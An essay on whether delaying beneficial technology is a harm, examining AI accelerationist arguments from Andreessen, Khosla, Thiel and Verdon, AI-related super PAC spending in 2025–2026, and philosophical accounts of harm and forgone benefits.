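# Whether Forgoing Beneficial Technology Is a Harm, and the Debate over AI Accelerationism

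## The claim that delay does harm, and what it assumes

People who make the argument from delay oppose slowing down a technology that would do good. They hold that when a life-saving discovery arrives later than it could have, those who died in the meantime are victims of the delay, and whoever caused the delay is responsible for their deaths. The argument is familiar in medicine, where critics direct it at slow regulators and at research-ethics committees. In the 2020s, investors and engineers who want artificial intelligence (AI) as soon as possible began using it against regulation and proposals for a pause.

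If a drug that would save 1,000 people a year reaches patients two years late, about 2,000 people die whom it would have saved. Later sales don't make up for these deaths, because the drug then saves the same 1,000 people a year that it would have saved anyway. The figure is the number of lives saved per year multiplied by the length of the delay, and it assumes that the drug works, that everyone who needs it gets it from the first day, and that the disease keeps killing at the same rate. Real cases seldom meet all these conditions. If the drug is still a candidate with a one-in-ten chance of working, the expected loss from a two-year delay is 200 deaths. Lives saved is also a coarse measure, because everyone dies eventually and the drug can only add years. If it would have given those 2,000 patients another 20 years on average, they lose 40,000 years of life between them, but they lose only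 1,000 if it would have given them six months each.

In a 2015 post on an Oxford blog, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu used a larger version of the same case, in which a disease kills 100,000 people a year, so each year's delay in finding a cure means 100,000 more deaths. He added that we cannot see who these people are, which partly explains why their deaths are easy to overlook. Nobody can identify the patient who would be alive if a trial had started a year sooner, whereas a volunteer who dies in a trial, as Jesse Gelsinger did in a trial of gene therapy, is known by name.

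Savulescu was defending the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose opinion piece *The moral imperative for bioethics* had appeared in the Boston Globe that August, amid calls for a moratorium on some uses of a new gene-editing technique. Pinker told bioethicists to "Get out of the way." He wrote that people had lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to disease and disability in 2010, and that even a one-year delay to an effective treatment could mean death or suffering for millions. The 2.5 billion figure measures the burden of disease, not the harm done by delay. To calculate that harm, somebody has to estimate how much of the burden a given line of research would have lifted, and how much sooner it would have done so without the obstruction.

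Neither man wanted to abolish the checks. Pinker thought existing safeguards already protected research subjects well enough. Savulescu disagreed. He thought an ethics committee should never have let researchers enrol patients with the mild form of Gelsinger's disease when they could have enrolled babies with the lethal form. He wanted less obstruction of good research, but also more vigilance against bad research.

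### Four ways to cause a delay

The two-year delay can arise at four points. An inventor may not pursue her idea for the drug, because she prefers other work or doubts that it will succeed. A funder may decline to pay for the trials. A regulator may forbid the drug's sale or the research that would have led to it. Or a developer may hold back the finished, tested drug, perhaps because it is waiting for a better price or worries about lawsuits.

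The same number of people die in all four cases, so someone who judges only by outcomes will see no moral difference between them. Many people will still feel one. The inventor has taken nothing from anybody. If she is guilty of anything, it is an omission, meaning that she did not do something she could have done. The patients lose a forgone benefit, a good they would have received if the technology had arrived earlier or at all. The funder is in much the same position, except that money refused to one drug usually goes to something else, possibly another drug with patients of its own. A regulator who forbids a sale stops people who want to supply the drug from providing it to people who want to take it. The developer with the full warehouse is harder to classify. It may interfere with nobody, yet the drug exists, the company knows that it works, and letting patients have it would cost far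 less than inventing it did.

It also matters how much of the delay any one party causes. Suppose the inventor doesn't develop her idea, but a rival laboratory would have the same drug ready only six months after she could have. Her inaction then causes six months of delay and 500 deaths, and the remaining year and a half has some other cause. If one of twenty possible funders refuses, that refusal may cause no delay. A national ban applies to every laboratory in the country, though none abroad, and a developer that owns the patent can prevent anyone else from supplying the drug.

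Each of these has a counterpart in AI. A researcher can decline to work on more capable systems, an investor can put money elsewhere, a government can prohibit certain kinds of training, and a company can finish a model and not release it. A reader who condemns the company with the full warehouse needs a further argument to condemn the researcher who never began.

In religious terms, the fault that critics allege is a "sin of omission", the failure to do a good that one could do. The Catholic Encyclopedia entry *Omission* (Delany, 1911) limits the term to what a person "can and ought to do", and *Whether omission is a special sin*, an article in Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologica*, limits it to "a good that is due". On that older understanding, a critic who accuses the idle inventor of a sin of omission must first show that she owed the drug to the patients.

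### Five premises, and a version with three

In full, the critics' argument against slowing AI has five premises:

1. A forgone benefit is a harm to the person who would have received it.
2. Those who cause a delay are responsible for it as they would be for a harm they had done.
3. Past delays to useful technologies have cost many lives.
4. Slower AI would cost many more.
5. The risks of speed do not outweigh this cost.

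The conclusion is that people who slow AI do wrong, and that the wrong resembles killing more than it resembles a failure of generosity.

Whether a forgone benefit is a harm depends on what harm is, and philosophers disagree about that. Whether those who cause a delay are responsible for the resulting deaths is a further question. Some defenders of medical research hold that anyone who delays a cure by a year is responsible for that year's deaths from the disease. Others think that causing a death is worse than letting it happen, and would ask which of the two a given delay does. Claims about past delays are matters of fact, while claims about AI are forecasts. A historian of medicine can count the patients who died before a drug now known to work became available, but nobody yet knows which cures AI will bring, or when. The record of past delays can show that caution sometimes leads to many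 deaths, but it cannot by itself show how many would result from delaying AI.

A weaker version of the argument leaves out harm and responsibility and keeps only the three claims about past delays, AI and the risks of speed. A loss can count in a decision even when causing it wrongs nobody. A government that lowers a speed limit should take into account the hours that drivers will lose, although it does not wrong them. Similarly, one can think that the inventor was within her rights and still think it a great pity that the drug came late. Opponents of the stronger argument can accept this weaker version. The Conversation's *Bioethics is a moral imperative*, a reply to Pinker in defence of bioethics, still finds his point about what people lose when research slows more compelling than the one before it.

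The drug case shows how the weaker version works. Suppose the two years go into an extra trial. There is a 90 percent chance that the drug is as good as it looks, and a 10 percent chance that it has a slow side effect that the trial would catch. Without the trial, the side effect would go unnoticed for five years and kill 3,000 more people a year than the drug saves. Waiting then leads to 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800 expected deaths and prevents 0.1 × 15,000 = 1,500, so it is better to release the drug now. If the chance of the side effect is 12 percent, waiting leads to 1,760 expected deaths and prevents 1,800, so it is slightly better to run the trial. The numbers are invented, but a shift of two percentage points changes the decision, and no one could know the probability that exactly. The comparison doesn't require anyone to settle what harm is or who would be to blame.

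The premises about harm and responsibility turn the criticism "this policy has very bad consequences" into the accusation "you killed these people", and anyone who accepts them will demand a much stronger justification from the person who delays. However, they do not establish that speed is better. A person who releases a drug that poisons its users has also harmed them, on any ordinary view, and is responsible for it. If deaths from delay count as harms done, they only have the same status as deaths from haste, and the two must still be compared. The stronger argument therefore depends as much as the weaker one on the claim that the risks of speed do not outweigh the losses from delay.

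### The worry on the other side

People who want to slow AI fear that fast development may itself kill. Some of the deaths could have familiar causes, such as a weapon that an AI system helped someone build. The larger fear is that if AI came to far exceed people in nearly every intellectual task, which is called superintelligence, its makers could not control it. That would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts that in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such dangers, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released.

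In the drug case, the side effect did damage for five years before doctors noticed it and stopped prescribing the drug, but nobody can withdraw a technology after it has caused human extinction. Pinker thought that in biomedicine "foreseeable harms can be dealt with as they arise" because he saw progress there as slow and hard-won, with the body resisting almost everything researchers try. He compared the work to Sisyphus pushing his rock and denied that it was like a runaway train. Much of the dispute between the two sides is over whether AI research is also slow and hard-won, so his reassurance does not automatically apply to AI.

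Pinker's second argument does bear on AI. He thought predictions about technology more than a few years ahead are so poor that policies based on them will probably do more harm than good. This weakens the case for halting research now for fear of a distant catastrophe, but it equally weakens forecasts of the lives AI will save in twenty years, including the critics' claim about the harm of slower AI. The reply to Pinker in The Conversation noted the tension between his prediction that delay would badly harm millions of people and his doubt, a paragraph later, that anyone could predict such things.

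Philosophers argued about the harm of delaying science in general before they argued about AI. Savulescu, who counted the deaths from slow medical research, also argued with Ingmar Persson that scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, because it puts ever more effective weapons within reach of people who would misuse them. Faster progress, they argued, increases this danger until someone finds a way to improve human moral character to match. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris answered by pointing to the harm done by delay. He thought such an improvement was a long way off and that safety can't be ensured in any case. Savulescu's two positions are compatible, because a cure for one disease carries different risks from a general rise in what science makes possible, and one can want the first sooner and the second later. AI is hard to place here because its advocates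 promise both cures for particular diseases and a general rise in scientific capability.

Accelerationism here means the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible and that slowing it is wrong. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and made this view a slogan in Silicon Valley. According to The New Atlantis, its members answer the fear of the unknown by saying that we will learn only by doing. Trial and error does teach people a lot, but only if they survive the mistakes.

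"Accelerationism" has an older political meaning. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, the British philosopher Nick Land described capitalism as a runaway process that grows in order to grow, with mankind as "its temporary host, not its master". He thinks the only way forward is further into this process, and he does not promise that people will be better off for it. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025), by Benjamin Noys, who coined the term as a critic, discusses a different and largely left-wing strand, whose followers hoped that technology would carry society past capitalism. Land's connection to present-day Silicon Valley is partly one of admiration. Sobchak reports in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* that the investor Marc Andreessen lists him as a "patron saint". But Andreessen's 2023 manifesto bases its case against slowing AI on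 the lives that AI could save, which Land's essay does not consider.

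## What accelerationist investors argue

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter, among people who hid their real names. On 31 May 2022, a user called "swarthy" published a newsletter defining it. Three of the founders soon took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys", according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. One called himself Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

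The movement's name plays on effective altruism, whose followers try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many effective altruists rank AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. The accelerationists opposed these people and called them "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. They generally think the danger from AI is negligible, and that if it isn't, many AI systems competing in a free market would contain it better than a government could.

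In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. By then the investors Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. Tan described a mild version of e/acc in a tweet quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023). He called himself a moderate Democrat, said that e/acc was nonpartisan, and put technological optimism and "as much human abundance as possible" at its centre. Xenogothic, a blog from the older accelerationist scene around Nick Land, described this with amusement as "a centrist accelerationism".

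People who call themselves accelerationists give different reasons for speed. Some say that AI will save lives, some that economies need new technology to keep growing, and Verdon says that physics favours ever more intelligence. Someone can accept any of these reasons and reject the others.

### The manifesto and the lives AI could save

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) argues that societies which stop growing start fighting over what they already have and eventually collapse. Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Andreessen thinks lasting growth has to come from technology, because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources run into physical and political limits. He argues that markets are the best way to get it, because knowledge of what people need is scattered among buyers and sellers and no central planner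 can collect it. He borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. In his account, new products lower prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things, and that spending pays for further invention.

Andreessen considers AI the most powerful part of this machine and calls it a "universal problem solver". He thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could fix. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI would have prevented them but was kept from existing. Whether failing to prevent a death is morally the same as causing one is a separate question.

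The manifesto then lists its enemies, which Andreessen says are bad ideas rather than bad people. They include "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He blames that principle for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. He considers this perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

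The manifesto doesn't estimate how many people AI would save, or how soon. Andreessen also doesn't argue there that the danger is small; he only lists existential risk as one of the names of a "mass demoralization campaign". He had made that argument four months earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he dismissed the fear as a moral panic and wrote that AI was no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Most people who worry about losing control of AI think it could happen without AI being alive, if a system pursued the wrong goal competently enough.

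The claim that any deceleration causes deaths is also broader than the examples support, since it covers even a month's delay to a program that writes advertisements. It also ignores the deaths a delay can prevent, which can outnumber those it causes, as with the drug and its extra trial.

A month later, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Vinod Khosla made a more concrete promise in The Information. Khosla had co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and called himself "the first venture investor in OpenAI". His article, *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, which he thought could have delayed AI's benefits to the world. He asked readers to imagine free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child, which he wrote were at stake.

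Free doctors are a better example than undiscovered cures in one respect, because medicine already knows how to treat many of the people who now die for lack of a doctor. But an AI doctor and the drugs it prescribes would still have to reach people who can't pay, and developing models faster doesn't achieve this by itself. *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, Chinasa Okolo's criticism of accelerationism in *Science* in October 2025, touches on this problem. Its title contrasts the drive for speed with AI that serves public purposes. If the aim is fewer deaths, it matters which systems people build and who can use them. A government could slow the development of the largest general models while paying for AI that reads chest X-rays in clinics without a radiologist, and it isn't obvious that more people would die as a result.

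Khosla also wrote that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones." This may well be true of ordinary start-ups. A venture fund that puts $10 million into a company can lose no more than that and might make $1 billion, so it does well to back bold founders and accept that most will fail. The same policy makes less sense if one of the failures could kill people who never invested. Khosla thought concern about existential risk was misplaced, and his comparison depends on his being right about that.

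### Growth and stagnation

Someone who doubts that AI will deliver the promised cures could still want it quickly because the rest of the economy has slowed down. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook, made this complaint well before the current AI boom, in his 2011 essay *The End of the Future*. He argued that progress since about the 1970s had been disappointing almost everywhere outside computing, including in energy, transport and medicine. His firm, Founders Fund, summarized the complaint as "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters", referring to the maximum length of a tweet at the time.

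Thiel blames much of the stagnation on regulation. He argues that governments regulated the physical world heavily but left software mostly alone, and that progress continued in software. On this view, regulating AI would stifle the one part of the economy that is still advancing, as regulation stifled the others. Andreessen makes the same argument about nuclear power. He recalls that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, which would have made the United States energy independent, and that the country never built them.

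American productivity growth did slow in the 1970s and, apart from a revival around the turn of the century, has mostly stayed below its post-war pace. The cause is harder to establish. Some economists think the easiest discoveries came first, so each new one takes more researchers than the last. If they are right, lifting regulation would do less than Thiel hopes, but the case for AI might be stronger, because AI could do the work of the extra researchers.

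The argument counts more heavily against a permanent slowdown in AI than a temporary one. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year is 4.4 times its original size after 50 years. If growth stops for one year and then resumes at the old rate, the economy reaches about 4.3 times its original size, which is 3 percent smaller than it would have been. If growth falls permanently to 2 percent, it reaches only 2.7 times its original size, which is nearly 40 percent smaller. Thiel and Andreessen are describing the permanent kind of loss, while most proposals for a pause describe the temporary kind. An accelerationist can answer that temporary restrictions tend to become permanent, and can reasonably cite nuclear power as an example. But that is a prediction about politics, and it would support writing an end date into the restriction as much as having no restriction.

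Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their innovations create. The rest goes to everyone else, so Andreessen calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". The estimate is good evidence against the view that technology enriches only its owners. However, it describes who received the gains from past innovations and doesn't predict how much damage a new one will do to bystanders.

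### Verdon's appeal to thermodynamics

Verdon argues from physics. In July 2022, he and another founder, who writes as bayeslord, set out the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. *Notes* starts from dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter under a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself to absorb and give off more of that energy. The founders argue that living things take in free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use), that those that do this better leave more copies of themselves, and that intelligence helps them find more energy. They describe firms and states as larger organisms that compete for resources in the same way, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that steers resources to whichever of them is most useful to civilisation.

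The two men conclude that the universe favours futures with a larger, smarter civilisation, and that people should follow this "will of the universe" by speeding up the process. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the principle, places it at the core of the movement and calls it "somewhat memetically sticky", meaning it spreads fairly easily.

The physics does not get them that far. The *Notes* rely on a family of results that includes one by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

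P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. For a breaking egg, σ is far larger, which is why a broken egg never reassembles itself. But the formula compares a process with its reversal, and Verdon needs to compare two different futures, such as one in which civilisation grows quickly and one in which it grows slowly. To rank them, one would also have to know how easily matter can get from its present state to each. Producing entropy quickly doesn't take intelligence, either. A forest fire turns the energy stored in the trees into waste heat far faster than any animal living there could.

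Even if the physics were right, it would only describe what tends to happen. A duty to help it happen would also require a reason to want it. A reader made this point in a comment under the *Notes* by imagining a doctor who says he could treat your mother's cancer, but that the universe wills her body to return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. Nobody would accept this, even if he described the nitrogen cycle correctly.

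Some accelerationists reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. But if faster progress is inevitable, the movement is unnecessary, since regulators cannot prevent that progress and there is little reason to campaign against them. If regulators can prevent it, then people can resist it, and accelerationists need to explain why they shouldn't. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects to the political use of this argument, in which people present a technological imperative as inevitable and then subordinate human dignity to it.

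Verdon could repair the argument by adding a premise about value, for instance that a universe with more intelligence is better. Many people would find that plausible up to a point. But the duty would then come from that premise, and the thermodynamics would only help predict which policies will work.

The added premise would also set him apart from the other investors. The *Notes* express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", and Verdon counts himself among the movement's "post-humanists", who expect intelligence to move into machines in order to spread to the stars. Someone who holds this view might not much mind if machines replaced humanity. Andreessen's argument about preventable deaths depends on the premise that human deaths matter enormously. Both men want AI sooner, but an AI that killed everyone and went on to settle the galaxy would be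 a disaster by Andreessen's standard and possibly a success by Verdon's.

The *Notes* also make a more ordinary argument, which doesn't rely on claims about the universe. It is that regulators work with simple models of a complicated society and incomplete information, and that their rules make firms more alike. Verdon and bayeslord cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population improves in proportion to the variation in fitness within it, and infer that a society with less variety adapts more slowly. This resembles Andreessen's point about central planners, and it's a good reason to distrust detailed rules about products that people can try and reject. But natural selection needs a population in which most members can fail without ending the process. A thousand start-ups meet that condition, but humanity doesn't, because there is only one.

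### Early investors on both sides

Khosla's firm invested in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI named Thiel as one of its backers when it launched in 2015, and Founders Fund had invested early in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google later bought. According to press reports, Andreessen Horowitz bought shares in OpenAI in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. Looking only at these investors, one might conclude that people who put money into AI early want it to go faster.

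Jaan Tallinn is the clearest counterexample. He helped build Skype, invested early in DeepMind, and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. Moratorium AI, a campaign website, quotes him as saying that he has not met anyone in an AI laboratory who puts the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1 percent. This is one man's report of his conversations, selected by a campaign for a moratorium, so it can't replace a survey. Still, an investor doesn't obviously help his own company by saying this, although cynics answer that calling a product dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

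Ian Hogarth, a British investor with a stake in Anthropic, made a similar argument in the Financial Times in April 2023, in an essay whose headline called for slowing "the race to God-like AI". Two months later the British government appointed him to lead the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, signed the pause letter and started his own AI company in the same year.

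The investors who urged caution kept investing. They may have thought that someone would build these systems anyway and that careful owners were better than careless ones. An accelerationist might say that they showed what they really believe by investing, but they may also expect to influence the outcome from inside. The investment alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### What the investors stand to gain

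Critics of the manifesto soon pointed out that its author makes his living from technology companies. 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* accuses Andreessen of attacking a straw man, since hardly anyone opposes technology as such. It argues that people disagree about how to use technology, and that letting markets alone decide, as he wants, favours venture capitalists over everyone else affected. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes both effective altruism and effective accelerationism as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses.

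If AI created $10 trillion of value and its makers kept 2 percent, the share Andreessen cites from Nordhaus, they would keep $200 billion. The public would receive 49 times as much, but a much smaller group of investors would share the $200 billion.

The usual reply is that a person's motive for making an argument does not refute it. If cheap AI doctors would save a million people a year, they would do so whether or not Khosla owned shares in OpenAI. This reply is correct, and it also applies to supporters of AI regulation, whom Andreessen has accused of having selfish motives. In his June 2023 essay, he compared some of them to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition, because large AI companies would gain from rules that kept smaller rivals out. Anthropic's investors could be such people, but that would have no bearing on whether an advanced AI could escape its makers' control.

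Motive matters when a listener has to take the speaker's word for something. Anyone can check the arithmetic of the growth argument, but people outside a laboratory can't easily check a claim that the next model will speed up cancer research or be safe, and much of the case for faster AI development consists of such claims. A reasonable listener will give less weight to these forecasts when they come from someone who profits if people believe them, and will look for forecasts from someone who doesn't. The same caution applies when a laboratory warns of dangers that it says only careful firms like itself can manage.

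### Political spending in 2025 and 2026

Money also affects which arguments politicians hear. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed the launch of Leading the Future, a group of super PACs and issue-advocacy organisations. A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. The group announced that it had $100 million. The same day, Sludge (2025) reported that Meta would spend tens of millions through its own super PAC in California.

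Leading the Future was modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Andreessen Horowitz also funded. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2024 Fairshake helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, a senator sceptical of cryptocurrency, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter's Senate campaign in California. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, was also a Fairshake spokesman.

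The reasons given at the launch differed from those in the manifesto. Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz warned that with the wrong policies "we risk ceding the future of AI", along with America's economic strength and national security. Andreessen had mentioned national strength in 2023, but he based his harshest accusation on preventable deaths. The firm has not dropped that older argument, and on 1 January 2026 it reissued the podcast episode in which Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discuss the manifesto. Federal Election Commission filings released in April showed that the two partners had given Leading the Future $25 million and that it held over $51 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026).

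Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-sponsored a law to regulate AI and was running for Congress. In June 2026, John O'Farrell, the first general partner Andreessen Horowitz hired, criticized the group in the New York Times in *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O'Farrell, 2026). He wrote that it was trying to intimidate politicians and had made no effort to argue for its own view of AI policy. He pointed out that its $6 million of advertisements against Bores hardly mentioned AI. One attacked Bores over work for the immigration authorities, making claims that he called false. O'Farrell granted that bad regulation could hobble the technology. He also opposed the spending by Public First Action, which Anthropic executives had backed to counter Leading the Future.

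Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, found that Bores had gained support after the attacks began, but he lost the primary the day after her article appeared. By then, Leading the Future had spent $8 million against him and the super PACs that favour AI safety had spent $19 million for him, according to Fortune (2026). The winner, Micah Lasher, then promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

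O'Farrell suggested that the industry put the money into a large project to show that AI can discover a cure for cancer. The project would test the claim that AI will deliver cures if people leave it alone. A committed accelerationist might answer that keeping regulators away from AI will bring more cures than any single project, but they would be assuming that the claim is true.

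## Whether losing a benefit is being harmed

Suppose a woman has the disease that the delayed drug treats. Without the two-year delay, she could have taken the drug in January and lived ten more years. Instead, she dies that autumn. Both sides agree that she has lost something, but Andreessen's charge of murder also requires that somebody harmed her.

Whether losing a benefit counts as being harmed also matters in politics. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the subject of Tahzib's *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, permits the state to interfere with people's choices only if those choices harm others or risk harming them. If a forgone benefit is a harm, a developer that keeps a finished drug in its warehouse harms the patients who need it, and Mill's principle no longer rules out a law forcing the company to sell it. An investor who wants the state to leave AI companies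 alone might therefore hesitate to accept that forgone benefits are harms.

### The counterfactual account

The obvious way to find out whether the delay harmed the woman is to ask how her life would have gone without it. The counterfactual comparative account of harm turns this question into a definition: an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off had it not happened. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, who reject the account, call it the most widely endorsed and discussed theory of harm. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, defends it and gives a more formal version:

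An event is overall harmful for a person if and only if it leaves them worse off than they are in the closest possible world where the event does not occur.

A possible world is a complete way things might have gone. The closest one is the one most like what really happened, apart from the changes needed to remove *e*. The size of the harm is the difference between the two lives:

harm = (how well her life goes without *e*) − (how well it goes with *e*)

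Suppose a regulator decides to keep the drug off the market for two years. Without that decision, the woman would have lived ten years longer, so the decision harms her by ten years of life. If illness would have made some of those years miserable, the harm is smaller. If the drug works for only half the people who take it, she lost either ten years or nothing because of the decision, and the expected harm is five years.

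The definition includes the word "overall" because an event can harm someone in one respect and benefit her in another. Hanna's example is life-saving surgery, which harms the patient by being invasive but benefits her on balance. A delay can also do both. If the drug causes severe nausea, the regulator has spared the woman the nausea but deprived her of the ten years, and whether the delay harmed her overall depends on how the two compare.

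### Batman's golf clubs

The usual objection is that too many things count as harms under this definition. In an example from Ben Bradley, which Hanna quotes, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, who would have been happy to have them, but the Joker talks Batman into keeping them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had given him the clubs, so the definition seems to imply that Batman has harmed him. Bradley finds this implausible: "Merely failing to benefit someone does not constitute harming that person."

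Hanna answers that the account has this result less often than people suppose. It applies to events, and it isn't obvious that Batman's never giving Robin the Batmobile is an event. Even a decision not to give something may not count as a harm. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg 2023) discusses Clark, who has a $50 bill in his pocket, wonders for no particular reason whether to give it to Jimmy, and decides against it. Without that decision, Clark might have stayed undecided or forgotten the idea, and Jimmy would have been no richer. If so, the decision didn't harm Jimmy.

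This matters a great deal for the argument from delay. An inventor who never thinks of working on the drug hasn't done anything that kept the woman from getting it. If the inventor considers the idea and drops it, the closest world in which she doesn't drop it may be one where she is still deciding and the woman still lacks the drug. A regulator's refusal is different when the manufacturer has the drug ready to ship, because patients would get it without the refusal. Justin Klocksiem, another defender of the account, proposed a rule of thumb that fits these cases: stepping in to stop a better outcome is probably a harm, while not stepping in to bring one about is probably a mere failure to benefit. Hanna thinks this is ingenious but incomplete, because how close the better outcome was also depends on details such as why a person changed his mind.

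So even on the definition most favourable to critics of delay, a forgone benefit is a harm only if some event prevented the person from receiving it. That is easier to show for a drug in a warehouse than for a cure that an AI system might have discovered. To say that a law slowing AI harmed this woman, one has to claim that without the law a laboratory would have built the system, the system would have found the cure, and the cure would have reached her before the autumn.

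One could avoid this burden by treating the absence of the cure as itself an event, so that not receiving it would harm her whatever the reason. But as Carlson and colleagues point out, this implies that people are harmed almost all the time. Even if Clark had given Jimmy the $50, Jimmy would, on this view, have been harmed by not receiving $1,000.

Where the account does imply that withholding a benefit is a harm, Hanna accepts the result. He imagines stealing medication that you are bringing to someone who needs it to survive, and she dies. The theft surely harms her, although it only prevented a benefit. The Joker harms Robin in the same way, on a much smaller scale. But the Joker affects Robin only by persuading Batman to change his mind. If Batman's change of mind doesn't harm Robin, it is hard to see how the Joker's persuasion could, so Hanna concludes that both do. Feit, in *Harming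 by Failing to Benefit* (2017), takes the same position and calls such cases "preventive harm". Anyone who still thinks golf clubs are too trivial can add a minimum size to the definition, and ten years of life would exceed any sensible minimum.

Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they are quicker to call an act harmful when they think it wrong or badly meant. Bradley agrees that this habit misleads people, since a boulder that falls on someone by accident harms him just as much as one that somebody pushed. If an act can be harmful without being wrong, Batman can harm Robin a little by keeping his golf clubs and still be entitled to keep them.

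### A wide definition makes harm less serious

This reply saves the definition, but it is less useful to someone who wants to accuse regulators of killing. The accusation is powerful because people think harm is especially serious. If changing your mind about a present is a harm, then you learn very little from calling something a harm about how bad it was or whether anyone should have avoided it. Hanna acknowledges this. His account explains which events are harmful, and he thinks further theories, about rights for example, are needed to explain how strong the reasons against them are.

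In *Bad Things*, Feit goes further and questions the common view that there are strong reasons against harming as such. Folland's *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) argues that this defence of the counterfactual account fails. If Folland is right, the account conflicts with what people normally think harm is, which is a reason to doubt it. If Feit is right, the account survives, but it gives a critic of delay little help. He can use it to show that the delay harmed the woman, but he must then argue separately that this harm was a grave matter. Losing ten years is plainly grave, but its gravity doesn't depend on whether philosophers call it a harm. Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) concludes that moral theory should stop relying on the notion of harm. The weaker version of the argument from delay doesn't need that notion, because it only compares outcomes.

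Klocksiem proposed another solution in *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022). He distinguished suffering a harm from being harmed by someone. Robin suffers a harm, but Batman doesn't harm him, because Batman is neither causally nor morally responsible for it. A regulator could use this distinction to say that the woman suffered a harm but nobody harmed her.

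Carlson and colleagues don't think that doing something that is a harm to a person can be separated so easily from harming that person. Just as someone who gives a kick has kicked, Batman has harmed Robin if he does something that is a harm to Robin. They also describe a case that is awkward for both Klocksiem and the counterfactual account. Batman owns a very good set of golf clubs and an even better one. He gives Robin the very good set, but would otherwise have given him the better one. Robin is delighted, but the definition implies that the gift harmed him.

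The same thing could happen with drugs. Suppose a company launches a drug that gives each patient eight more years of life, when it would otherwise have launched a version that gives ten. The launch then harms every patient by two years, even though each lives eight years longer than with no drug. Most people would say instead that the company had helped its patients and could have helped them more. Much of the loss from slower AI might be like this, if patients still got better treatments every year but each treatment was less advanced than it could have been.

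### Other places to measure from

Many people instinctively measure harm from a fixed point, such as what a person normally has or what others owe her. Joel Feinberg, the best-known philosopher to take this approach, argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that the kind of harm that concerns the criminal law is a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs her. He also thought that rescuing a drowning child is quite different from giving the child a windfall, because the rescue only returns the child to a normal condition.

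If normal means healthy, the woman is below normal and the drug would have brought her back to it. Keeping the drug from her is then more like leaving a child in the water than like keeping the golf clubs. But if normal means what usually happens to people with her disease, dying from it was normal until the drug arrived. Before insulin came into use in 1922, a child with type 1 diabetes normally died within a year or two, and now such a child normally grows up. On this second meaning, going without a new treatment looks like a harm only once the treatment has become usual, so the first people who miss out on it lose only a windfall.

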